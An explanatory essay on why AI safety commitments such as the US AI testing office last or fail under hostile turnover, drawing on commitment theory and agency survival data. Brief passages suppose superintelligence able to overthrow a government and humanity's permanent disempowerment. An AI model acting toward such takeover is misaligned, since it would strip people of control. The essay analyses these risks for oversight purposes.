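# How safety commitments survive changes of government and leadership, and what this means for AI

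## What a long-term safety commitment is and how it ends

The US Department of Commerce has a small office that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It opened under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026. The office still exists, but has the commitment behind it survived?

A safety commitment is a promise, rule or institution meant to constrain people who will hold power later. Turnover is the replacement of whoever is in charge, through an election, an appointment, a dismissal or a change of ownership. It is hostile when the newcomers oppose the commitment they inherit. Durability is how long a commitment keeps constraining behavior, which can be much shorter than how long it exists in name. Political scientists often call a policy durable only if it outlasts at least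 one electoral cycle.

### Three endings

Termination is the formal end of a commitment by repeal, abolition or withdrawal. Donald Trump terminated Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025.

Starvation means leaving an institution in existence but taking away its money, staff or leaders. For example, in December 2019 the World Trade Organization's court of appeal lost the quorum it needs to hear cases, after the United States had spent two years blocking new judges.

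Conversion keeps the body or rule but changes its purpose. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, opens with the example of the British House of Lords. When the Labour Party was founded in 1900, it wanted to abolish this chamber of hereditary aristocrats. No government ever did, but Parliament cut the chamber's powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary peers around 2000, and the Lords became a notable defender of civil liberties. So conversion can be an improvement. It can also happen without any change to a rule's text because, as Mahoney and Thelen point out, officials who interpret and enforce an old rule have room to apply it in new ways.

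Termination requires an open act, so the commitment's defenders can see it coming and fight it. Starvation may require only an unfilled vacancy, and conversion only a new list of tasks, without any vote.

The American testing office has had both. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported the latest director's departure in July, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. As for conversion, the office was first renamed in June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out a new list of tasks. The office would keep testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers.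 It would also assess rival countries' systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a note for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described this as the same core mission under a new name. The second renaming changed even less. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence".

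If the commitment was for the government to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities, it has survived so far. The case that it has survived is much weaker if the commitment was for an office at arm's length from the White House to tell the public what it found. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House now expects informal reports from the office's staff. In August, members of Congress began asking why the office had stopped publishing its test results. The office has not stopped publishing altogether. Its parent agency, NIST, is taking comments until February 2027 on the office's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user.

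### What it takes to undo a commitment

Much depends on the legal form a commitment takes. The table runs roughly from the weakest American instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | By what step |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Whoever made it, or a successor | Stop honoring it |
| Executive order | Any later president | Sign a new order |
| Budget line | Congress | Leave it out of the next spending law |
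| Statute | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Pass a repeal |
| Executive agreement with another country | Any later president | Give notice under the exit clause |
| Ratified treaty | In practice, any later president | Give notice under the exit clause |
| Constitutional rule | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states |

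There is no formal procedure for ending a pledge, which is one reason it is hard to say when one has ended. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety pledges under Biden. In September 2026 Trump asked them for a new voluntary pact built on "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

An executive order directs federal agencies, and a president can revoke it at any time. A president can also end bodies that rest on presidential authority alone. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that Trump's new AI group has no statutory authority, so the next president could dissolve it without anyone's approval. Regulations that agencies write under an order are harder to undo, because repealing them requires a new round of public notice and comment, and a court can review the outcome.

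Every instrument in the table except a budget line stays in force until someone acts against it. Congress has to renew annual spending each year, so the money ends if members fail to agree.

Once a commitment is in statute, a hostile president can no longer end it alone. Most repeals also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to close debate. The testing office lacks this protection, and some members of Congress want to provide it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the office into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many technical experts the office could hire. He withdrew both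 because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

The word "authorize" matters a lot in that bill. An authorization permits later spending laws to provide money, but it provides none itself. Congress could pass Obernolte's bill and then appropriate half the sum, or nothing, and a president could leave the director's chair empty. A statute makes termination hard and leaves starvation fairly easy. (Turnover can also kill a law before it exists. Any bill that Congress has not passed when a new Congress convenes, as one will in January 2027, lapses, and its sponsors have to start over.)

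International instruments do not fit the ladder well. They rank high because other governments may retaliate against a country that breaks them, or trust its next promise less, but they are easy to leave under domestic law. A president can enter an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, and a successor can leave it the same way, as Trump has twice done with the Paris climate agreement. A treaty is not much harder to leave than an executive agreement. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Jimmy Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan, and later presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. The notice period in the exit clause and the reaction of the other parties still constrain them. Congress can also restrict withdrawal by law, as it did in 2023 when it barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval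 of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

Writing a commitment into law makes it harder to undo. Constitutional rules are the hardest to remove, but even they need continuing support. Americans repealed Prohibition less than fifteen years after the states ratified it. Mahoney and Thelen argue more generally that "there is nothing automatic, self-perpetuating, or self-reinforcing about institutional arrangements".

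The order also varies by country. A British government with a solid majority can repeal a statute by simple majority vote, so putting a safety body into law protects it less there than in the United States.

Company commitments also vary in how hard they are to undo. The easiest to change is a policy document, such as a frontier safety framework, in which a company publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Management can replace it at any time. A board resolution binds management, but a later board can rescind it by majority vote, so its survival depends on whoever elects the directors. A charter is harder to change. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, an amendment normally needs the approval of the board and a majority of the voting shares, and a charter can set stricter requirements. These requirements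 offer little protection if one person holds most of the votes.

If a company makes a safety commitment in a contract, it needs the other party's consent to get out. Otherwise it must breach the contract and face a claim for damages. A buyer of the company usually inherits the obligation, but the other party may not want to enforce it. Only a legal duty is beyond the company's power to cancel, and how long that duty lasts depends on legislators and regulators, who also change. Roll Call describes draft legislation by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would write the federal testing office into law and override many state AI laws. This would make the office harder to abolish, but it would also end a number of commitments set out in state law.

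### How long AI commitments must hold

Many policies can lapse for a few years and return without lasting damage. The case for a stronger commitment in AI rests on irreversible harms. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish between recoverable catastrophes and existential ones, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from which humanity could not recover. Societies usually improve their safeguards after an accident, but they could not do so after an existential catastrophe, so the safeguard has to work the first time. Grey and Segerie add that competition pushes developers to release systems before testing them enough, and that capabilities often appear sooner than experts expect. A safeguard must therefore be working on a date nobody knows, under whoever is in charge, and probably while rivals are giving that person reasons to drop it.

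This argument depends on its premise about irreversible harm. Grey and Segerie acknowledge disagreement over how much attention unlikely catastrophes deserve compared with the harms AI already causes. Someone who cares mainly about present harms, such as biased hiring software, has less need for an unbroken commitment, because a rule that lapses and returns can still prevent most of the harm it targets.

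How long a safety commitment must last depends on how fast AI progresses, and informed people disagree about that by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months with a roughly fixed stock of computing power. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

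Two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had forecast that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US testing office who now sits on OpenAI's board, gave the shortest horizon. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

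These forecasts are of somewhat different events, but each can be converted into the number of US elections that a commitment made in December 2026 would have to outlast.

| Forecast | Counting to | Federal elections | Presidential inaugurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, one-in-three chance | November 2027 | 0 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo, better than even | End of 2028 | 1 | 0 |
| Patel | End of 2030 | 2 | 1 |
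| Erdil, median | End of 2040 | 7 | 3 |

The sitting president stays in office throughout the two shortest horizons. Durability across administrations then matters less than what current leaders do, and a statute that takes two years to pass may come too late. Horizons that run past January 2029 are certain to include a new president, because the Constitution bars Trump from a third election. On Erdil's median estimate, a commitment has to survive three inaugurations. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, independently of the others, its chance of surviving all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

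The counts are minimums because a forecast of this kind only dates the arrival of the systems that the commitments are for, and safeguards will still be needed after that. Counting elections also misses a lot of turnover. The testing office, for example, lost both of its 2026 directors without an election.

A safety commitment should not be designed around a single forecast. Erdil's numbers leave a real chance of very fast progress by 2029 and an even chance that full automation comes after 2040. Forecasts can also change faster than legislatures can act. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind after about three months of news. A commitment that is in place by 2028 and sturdy enough for 2040 would work whether progress is fast or slow, whereas one designed to last only until 2028 would not.

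### What the evidence can show

Nobody has yet observed an AI safety commitment for fourteen years, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields. Theory can explain why a successor would keep a burdensome promise that someone else made, and when those reasons stop applying, but not how likely the promise is to survive. Survival statistics can estimate that likelihood from hundreds of agencies and treaties over decades, but the results depend on what the researcher counts as an ending. The American testing office could count as one surviving agency or as three agencies, two of which have ended, depending on how the researcher treats a change of name. Either way, the data would not show that it has no director.

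Case histories of space stations, arms control and climate policy are better at detecting starvation and conversion, because they cover funding and purpose as well as legal status. But they suffer from selection bias, since historians write about famous survivors and collapses, and a commitment that faded quietly may have no written history. The record of AI safety bodies and AI companies is the closest match to the question, but it starts in 2023 and includes only one change of US president. Surveys and experiments can test, years before any real decision, whether voters say they would punish a leader for dropping an inherited promise.

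## Theory: why successors keep or break inherited commitments

### When a well-meaning successor breaks a promise

Commitments can fail even if every successor shares the goals of the people who made them. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, show how this happens with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for levees. But people who suspect that it would protect houses once they exist build anyway, and the government then pays for the levees.

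Suppose living on the plain is worth 10 to the people who would move there, a flood would do 20 of damage to their houses, and levees would cost taxpayers 15. Once the houses are built, the government will pay for levees because they cost less than the flood damage. The residents end up 10 better off, but the country as a whole is 5 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. A government that could bind itself never to build levees would avoid this loss, because people would not move there if they faced 20 of damage for a benefit of 10.

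Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. This can happen whenever people act now on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, a policymaker who picks the best option from that point on ignores how the expected policy influenced them. Kydland and Prescott stressed that such a policymaker need not be stupid, evil or shortsighted. Stokey (2003) noted in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict of interest.

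Suppose a government announces that it will block any AI model that fails a safety test. A developer spends billions on its next model, hospitals and banks plan around it, and the model narrowly fails the test. Blocking it would waste that investment, so even an official who supports the rule may grant an exception. If developers foresee the exception, they have less reason to make their models safe.

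Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when they were broken, and procedures that made them slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. That delay would be uncomfortably long for AI, where the shortest forecasts end within a year. The exception for emergencies is also a weakness, because a successor who wants to drop a rule can always declare one.

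The bigger gap in Kydland and Prescott's model is that everyone has the same fixed objective. They mention that a change of administration alters what people expect, but they do not model a new government that wants houses built on the flood plain. Explaining hostile turnover requires a theory in which the parties want different things.

### Tying the ruler's hands

England's Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but demanded a renewal, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, used this history to explain how a ruler who has the power to break a promise can still get people to believe it.

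Concern for reputation gives a king who will want another loan a reason to repay this one, but North and Weingast argue that it isn't enough when he is under pressure. A ruler fighting an expensive war may not survive long enough to need the next loan, so getting money now matters much more than future credit. A government that believed it was about to lose a decisive AI race would be in a similar position, and concern for its reputation might not restrain it much.

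Shared power worked better, on their account. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loan accounts, and it would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest. Lenders responded by lending more, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, most of it to pay for a war with France.

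The new king had two reasons to accept these limits. Parliament had removed two kings within living memory and could credibly threaten to remove another. It also agreed to vote enough tax revenue for William to fight his war, so he had less need to break them. North and Weingast call an arrangement self-enforcing if the main parties still have an incentive to stick to it after making it. The tax revenue seems as important as the threat. A commitment is safer if the people it binds can get what they badly need without breaking it.

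### Insulating an agency

Modern safety commitments often depend on an agency, and an elected leader can redirect an agency without breaking any formal promise. Legislators therefore sometimes insulate the agency from the leader by giving its heads fixed terms, letting it bypass the White House budget review, or writing its duties into law in great detail. Political scientists have two main explanations for why legislators do this.

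Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) argues that coalitions in power insulate agencies to protect them from future opponents. A coalition knows that it may lose the next election and that its rivals will then inherit the agency, so it uses its time in office to restrict what they can do with it. The drawback is that these restrictions also bind the agency's friends. In a passage quoted at length in de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), Moe says that winners choose designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone". Opponents usually influence the design too. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, gives the example of OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety. Labor added awkward provisions to force the agency to act, and business obtained a fragmented structure that made acting harder.

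McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explain insulation as a bargain between people who hold power at the same time. The House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the current one, yet refuse to agree on it because each fears that another will distort it later. The main worry is the president, who runs most agencies. Specific statutes and strict procedures remove the opportunity to distort the policy, so the three can agree on it. In their opening example, the Clean Air Act, Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency make rules with few formalities in 1970, but in 1977 it required a fuller written record and clearer reasons for each decision.

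Both explanations have the same problem, which Lewis (2004) pointed out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. Insulation is itself only law, so a newly elected majority that wants to destroy a policy can also repeal the fixed terms and procedures that protect it. Moe replies that passing any law in the United States is so hard that whatever passes tends to stay. Lewis does not think this is enough, because American agencies do get abolished, and turnover makes this more likely.

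Lewis's own explanation is that insulated agencies survive because Congress continues to like them. An agency that the president cannot easily redirect will stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, and Congress would have to act to abolish it. In Lewis's data, insulated agencies do last longer. To illustrate the motive for insulation, he cites Senator Harry Truman, who in 1938 wanted the nation's waterways regulated by the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress abolished in 1995, because "Transportation should be no political football".

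If Lewis is right, insulation protects an AI testing office against a hostile president much better than against a hostile Congress. But even against a president, insulation may not hold in practice. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions despite laws limiting their removal.

### Who holds the vetoes

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. People usually conclude from North and Weingast that adding veto players makes commitments safer. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, agrees that this holds on average, but shows that extra vetoes are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a commitment safe.

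A veto protects a commitment only if someone who wants the commitment holds it. After the revolution of 1688, most members of Parliament were landowners, whose taxes serviced the debt, so default would have saved them money. Stasavage argues that London's lenders were safe because they belonged to the Whig party, a coalition that voted together on religion and foreign policy as well as finance. When the Whigs lost ground to the Tories, confidence in the debt fell. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) uses statistical tests on borrowing costs and Bank of England share prices to date the real break to 1715, when the Whigs gained unchecked control of British political institutions, almost three decades after the revolution. In France that same year, reformers proposed a limited monarchy so that it could repudiate the debt.

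Vetoes can even work against a commitment. Suppose tax revenue falls unexpectedly and the government cannot pay its creditors without a new tax. If one veto player blocks the tax, the government defaults even though nobody voted for default. Stasavage's point applies to any promise that requires new action to keep. An AI testing office needs new money every year, so the same vetoes that protect its statute from repeal can also block its funding. A safety standard written around the models of 2026 will need revising, and any veto player can hold up the revision.

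Delegation can shift this default outcome. The Bank of England could cut off credit if the government failed to pay, so inaction no longer favored the defaulter. But a legislature can take back a delegated power, and Stasavage concludes that the arrangement holds only if the lenders' allies control at least one veto. A comparable design for an AI safety body would be a levy on developers that continues until Congress repeals it. Its supporters would need to win one vote against repeal instead of an annual vote for funding.

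### Constituencies and sunk investments

Insulation offers little protection in a parliamentary system like Britain's. Lewis notes that politicians there protect their policies in other ways, such as paying out benefits early, spreading them widely and organizing the people who receive them. These methods rely on what political scientists call policy feedback, in which a policy creates groups that later defend or attack it.

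Paul Pierson, who did much to develop the idea, studied how Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher tried to shrink the welfare state in the 1980s. Reagan largely failed to cut Social Security, which tens of millions of Americans had paid into or were drawing benefits from. Thatcher did cut Britain's state earnings-related pension, which had started only in 1978 and which few people yet relied on.

Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after enactment, told the Niskanen Center's podcast that laws are most vulnerable in their first decade, before they have built a constituency. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, survived ten years of attacks and kept its ban on charging sick people more, but Congress repealed several measures meant to control costs, including a tax on expensive health plans. The economists involved had considered these measures among the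 most important parts of the law. Patashnik puts more weight on organized interest groups than on opinion polls taken when a law passes. He also cites evidence that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to face repeal.

By Patashnik's account, a policy is likely to run into trouble when it spreads its benefits thinly over many people and imposes large short-term losses on a few. AI safety rules fit this pattern. A rule that prevents an AI catastrophe benefits almost everyone, but nobody can tell when it has saved them, while the companies it delays know exactly what they lose. Many public health rules have lasted despite a similar problem, so it can be overcome. Still, supporters of an AI safety rule probably cannot wait for a constituency to form by itself.

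Private investment can give firms a reason to defend a policy. In *Policy Persistence* (1999), the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris modeled how firms respond to a new policy by spending money to benefit from it. The policy is then worth more to them, so they will lobby harder to keep it. As a result, a policy can outlast its original justification and remain in place when voters would no longer choose it. In AI, firms that sell audits or secure testing facilities would have such a stake in a testing requirement. A developer that had already paid for compliance might also have one, if repeal would let in cheaper rivals.

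People build houses on the flood plain because they expect the government to give in, and their investment makes it give in. Investment by an auditing firm has the opposite effect. The firm invests because it expects the government to keep the rule, which makes the rule more likely to last. Whether a new AI rule survives therefore depends partly on which side invests first. If data centers are built several years before auditors have customers, most of the money already invested will belong to those who favor repeal. The mechanism can also protect bad rules, because auditors will defend a useless test as loyally as a useful one.

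### The successor's rule

These theories fit into one comparison. A successor repeals an inherited commitment when it believes the gain from repeal exceeds the burden of reversal plus the future value lost. Lewis gives a narrower version for agencies, in which Congress tolerates an unwelcome agency until the harm to the median member of Congress equals the burden of abolishing it.

Suppose a new government would gain 10 from dropping a safety rule, but would lose the equivalent of 3 in lawsuits, votes and legislative time. Keeping the rule brings in cooperation from other countries worth 1 a year, starting next year. A patient government that values each year at 90% of the one before counts this cooperation as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9. It keeps the rule, because repeal would gain it 10 and lose it 12. A government in a panic that values each year at half the one before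 counts the same cooperation as only 1. It repeals the rule, because it would gain 10 and lose only 4. The two governments face the same rule, voters and law, and differ only in how much they value the future. The second is in the same position as North and Weingast's king at war, who has stopped caring about his future credit.

Friendly veto players, insulation and organized beneficiaries all make reversal harder. Organized beneficiaries may also reduce the gain from reversal, since the new government may want their support. The future value of keeping a commitment can include restraint by domestic rivals. De Figueiredo modeled two parties that take turns in office and can each dismantle the other's programs. If both gain enough from leaving those programs alone, they can do so indefinitely. Uncertainty about who will win makes this easier, whereas in Moe's account it drives parties to insulate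 everything. In de Figueiredo's model, when one side is almost sure to keep winning, only the weaker side insulates its programs, because it will seldom be in office to protect them.

A government can also leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. In the example, the patient government would come out 2 behind if it repealed the rule. Suppose that ending enforcement would gain it 7 of the 10 and lose it only 2, since this needs no vote and few people would notice. It would then come out 5 ahead. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rulemaking, similarly observes that new majorities in Congress may find it easier to redirect an agency through oversight and spending than to overturn its law. If a commitment is made harder to repeal but no harder to leave unenforced or underfunded, successors may end it that way instead.

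The comparison is useful only if someone estimates its terms before the outcome is known. Otherwise it can fit any outcome, because one can call the downsides of reversal large if the commitment survived and small if it ended.

### Survival over several turnovers

Each turnover puts a commitment at risk again. If q is the chance that a turnover brings in a hostile successor, and r is the chance that a hostile successor repeals the commitment, then the commitment ends at any given turnover with probability qr and survives n turnovers with probability (1 − qr)ⁿ.

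With q = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the commitment has an 80% chance of surviving each turnover and a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of surviving five. Halving r to 0.2 raises the five-turnover chance to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Halving q would have the same effect, but the people who design a commitment can do little about who wins later elections and have more influence over r.

The formula assumes that turnovers are independent, meaning that q and r never change and the result of one turnover doesn't help predict the next. It also assumes that only hostile successors repeal commitments. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some of the errors make the formula's estimate too high while others make it too low.

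| Assumption | Chance of surviving five turnovers |
|---|---|
| q = 0.5, r = 0.4 | 33% |
| r halved to 0.2 | 59% |
| Friendly successors also repeal, with a 10% chance | 24% |
| Two parties alternate, hostile one first | 22% |
| Two parties alternate, friendly one first | 36% |
| r is 0 for half of commitments and 0.8 for the rest | 54% |

The friendly successors who repeal a commitment correspond to Kydland and Prescott's well-meaning policymakers. Alternation matters because American presidents come from two parties, and a party that fought a law's passage may still resent the law when it returns to power. In the last row, the average r is still 0.4, but the strong commitments survive every time while the weak ones mostly fail early. A commitment of unknown strength therefore has a better chance of surviving in the long run than the simple formula gives.

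Patashnik's vulnerable first decade breaks the assumption in another way. If r falls steadily from 0.6 at the first turnover to 0.2 at the fifth, the chance of surviving all five is 32%, close to the baseline. But a commitment that survives the first three turnovers then has a 77% chance of surviving the next two, compared with 64% if r had stayed at 0.4. Defenders should therefore probably spend most of their effort early. A shared shock, such as a war or an AI race that makes every successor want to drop the rule, would instead raise r late in a commitment's life, when its defenders may have relaxed.

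The formula does not include time. Five changes of president would take at least sixteen years if each served a full term, but an agency can change directors several times within one presidency. The formula also counts only repeal as failure, so an office with too little funding to do its work still counts as surviving.

### When good procedures help a bad successor

Kydland and Prescott recommended clear rules because everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes a successor who does not need to break the rules. Peterson considers governments' own use of AI, for example to decide benefit claims or regulatory cases. Officials can defend these decisions in court only if they follow written criteria and keep records, so agencies build a review procedure that passes or flags each proposed action. A later government inherits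 this procedure and can study it.

In Peterson's model, some actions are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and others are contested. A bad-faith successor who wants to weaken democratic checks can break the law openly and risk getting caught, or submit variants of a contested action until one is approved. If each variant has a 1% chance of being both harmful and approved, 200 attempts give the successor an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful variant approved.

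Codification, meaning more standardized and repeatable review, has opposite effects on the two methods. It makes open abuse easier to detect. It also makes the pass-or-flag boundary more stable, so whatever a successor learns from one attempt is more useful in the next. Peterson combines the two in a formula for total risk:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × (1 − p)

Here F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds and p is the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency with no codification has F₀ = 60% and p = 0. Moderate codification lowers F₀ to 8% and raises p to 22%, so total risk falls from 60% to 28%. Heavy codification lowers F₀ to 1% but raises p to 39%, so total risk rises to 40%. The early rules prevented most of the open abuse, while the later ones mainly helped the successor learn which abuses the rules would allow.

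The turning point depends on Peterson's assumptions, and Peterson offers no data to test them. More detailed rules might also shrink the contested group, and Peterson accepts that the danger may never appear if they shrink it fast enough. Peterson separates auditability, the record-keeping that helps outsiders see what officials did, from standardization, which helps insiders predict what will pass, and argues that only standardization adds to the risk. As safeguards, Peterson proposes limiting how many variants officials can submit, keeping the reviewers separate from the people who carry out the decision, and giving courts or other bodies the means to reverse abuses quickly.

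Only part of this carries over to commitments that restrain AI developers. Peterson's mechanism needs many similar decisions with quick feedback, and a hostile director of an office that tests a limited number of frontier models would have few chances to experiment. Such a director could use simpler methods, such as dropping a test. Developers are better placed to exploit a fixed procedure. If an office publishes its exact test questions and pass mark, a company can run the test privately thousands of times and adjust its model until it passes, whether or not the model has become safer. New managers who inherit a frontier safety framework with precise thresholds could do the same with their own company's tests. An office can reduce this risk by publishing its methods and results while keeping some test questions secret and changing them regularly, but outsiders then have to trust whoever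 chooses the questions, and that person may be replaced at the next turnover.

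## Survival statistics for US agencies and programs

In 1976 Herbert Kaufman tested political scientists' claim that government agencies almost never end by comparing lists of US agencies from 1923 and 1973. He found that only about 15% of the agencies on the older list had ended. But agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 were on neither list, so his method missed most short-lived agencies and overstated how long agencies generally last.

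Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by tracking 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, each from its start. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the share in his 2004 study of almost the same agencies.

### Hazard rates and censoring

The hazard rate is the chance that something that still exists will end in the next period. Suppose 100 agencies open, 10 close in the first year and 9 close in the second. The hazard is 10% in both years, because the 9 closures came from the 90 agencies that remained. Lewis's data contain 251 endings in about 6,500 agency-years, so the average hazard was a little under 4% a year. At a steady 4%, half of all agencies would be gone in 17 years.

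Counting agency-years also helps with agencies that outlive the study. The Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970 and was still running when Lewis's data stopped, so the data show only that it lasted at least 27 years. Statisticians call such a lifespan censored. Recording it as 27 years would understate it, and dropping censored agencies would leave out many of the longest-lived ones. Survival models instead count the agency as at risk of being abolished in each of those 27 years and leave out later years. About two in five of the agencies in Lewis's data have censored lifespans.

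A remaining problem is that these models assume every agency will end someday. To see how much this mattered, Lewis reran the analysis as if the surviving agencies had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The effects of an agency's fixed features shrank but stayed statistically significant.

### What turnover does

An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who held office when it was created. Agencies spent a little under half their years under such presidents. If we ignore everything else that affects survival, the average annual risk of just under 4% therefore splits into roughly 3% under a president from the same party and 5% under one from a different party. Over a four-year term, an agency's chance of ending is 11% under a same-party president and 19% under a different-party president.

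These figures can replace some of the invented ones in the survival formula. With them, r, the chance that a hostile successor ends an agency, is 0.19 per term, about half the 0.4 in the earlier example. But friendly successors are more likely to end an agency than the example assumed. If each kind of president is equally likely, about 44% of agencies survive five terms, and more than a third of the risk comes from presidents of the founding party.

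The hazard was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, presumably because an agency's defenders then controlled neither branch. A new majority in the House made little difference by itself. The hazard was highest when an agency created under one party's full control of government later faced the other party in full control. Lewis reports that the hazard in this case was 236% higher than under a divided government in which the same parties still held the positions they held at the agency's creation.

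Lewis's figure of 236% is probably too low, because he added three separate effects that should be multiplied in this kind of model. Multiplying his coefficients gives a hazard nearly five times the baseline, an increase of about 385%. With a baseline hazard of 3% a year, an agency would normally have a 94% chance of surviving two years. Two years of hostile unified government would reduce that chance to 81% using Lewis's figure, or 73% using the multiplied one.

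War raised an agency's hazard of termination to about two and a half times its peacetime level. Lewis attributes this to presidents reorganizing agencies to mobilize for a conflict, so an agency can disappear even if no one opposed it.

Agencies that Congress created by statute were terminated at about half the rate of those that presidents or their appointees created on their own. William Howell and David Lewis showed in *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002) that presidents and their subordinates set up most postwar agencies without legislation. In Lewis's 2004 data, only 42% of agencies began with a statute.

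### What design does

Lewis's 2004 study found that three forms of insulation were each associated with longer agency survival: fixed terms for an agency's leaders, party balancing (a legal cap on how many of a body's members may belong to one party), and exemption from White House review of the agency's budget requests. Lewis estimated that agencies exempt from budget review had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. The gap for fixed terms was much smaller, at 35% with them and 25% without.

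Lewis found that commissions ended sooner than agencies with a single head, after accounting for their other features. This was surprising because reformers often propose boards of several members on the grounds that a president would have to replace more people to control them. Lewis suggests that commissions were easier targets because official reports had criticized the form as slow and inefficient. Commissions with fixed terms and party balancing did last longer than most agencies, so longer life was associated with those protections rather than with the number of people at the top.

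Lewis's model can estimate the lifespan of an agency with a particular design. It treats the natural logarithm of the agency's life as a sum of coefficients plus a normally distributed random term with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.39. The median life is e to the power of that sum. For an agency created by executive action with no special features, the sum is just the constant, 2.26, so the median life is e^2.26, or about 10 years. Creation by statute adds 0.49, which raises the median to 16 years. Fixed terms add another 0.43, which raises it to 24 years. A commission structure subtracts 0.69, which halves the median.

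The chance of lasting at least t years is 1 − Φ((ln t − sum)/1.39), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The last column of the table uses t = 14, because an agency founded now would be 14 at the end of 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation.

| Design | Sum | Median life | Chance of lasting 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action, single head | 2.26 | 10 years | 39% |
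| Statute, single head | 2.75 | 16 years | 53% |
| Statute, single head with a fixed term | 3.18 | 24 years | 65% |
| Statutory commission, neither fixed terms nor party balancing | 2.06 | 8 years | 34% |
| Statutory commission with both | 3.65 | 38 years | 77% |

A statutory commission whose members the president can replace at will survives slightly less well than an office that a president created alone. Congress would do better to give a new agency a single head than to set up such a commission.

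An agency's job also affects how long it lasts. Regulatory agencies lasted about two and a half times as long as others with the same design, a larger difference than fixed terms made. An office that only tests and advises does not get this advantage.

Agencies' lifespans vary widely around the medians by chance. With σ at 1.39, about two-thirds of agencies last between a quarter and four times the median, or 4 to 63 years for a plain statutory agency.

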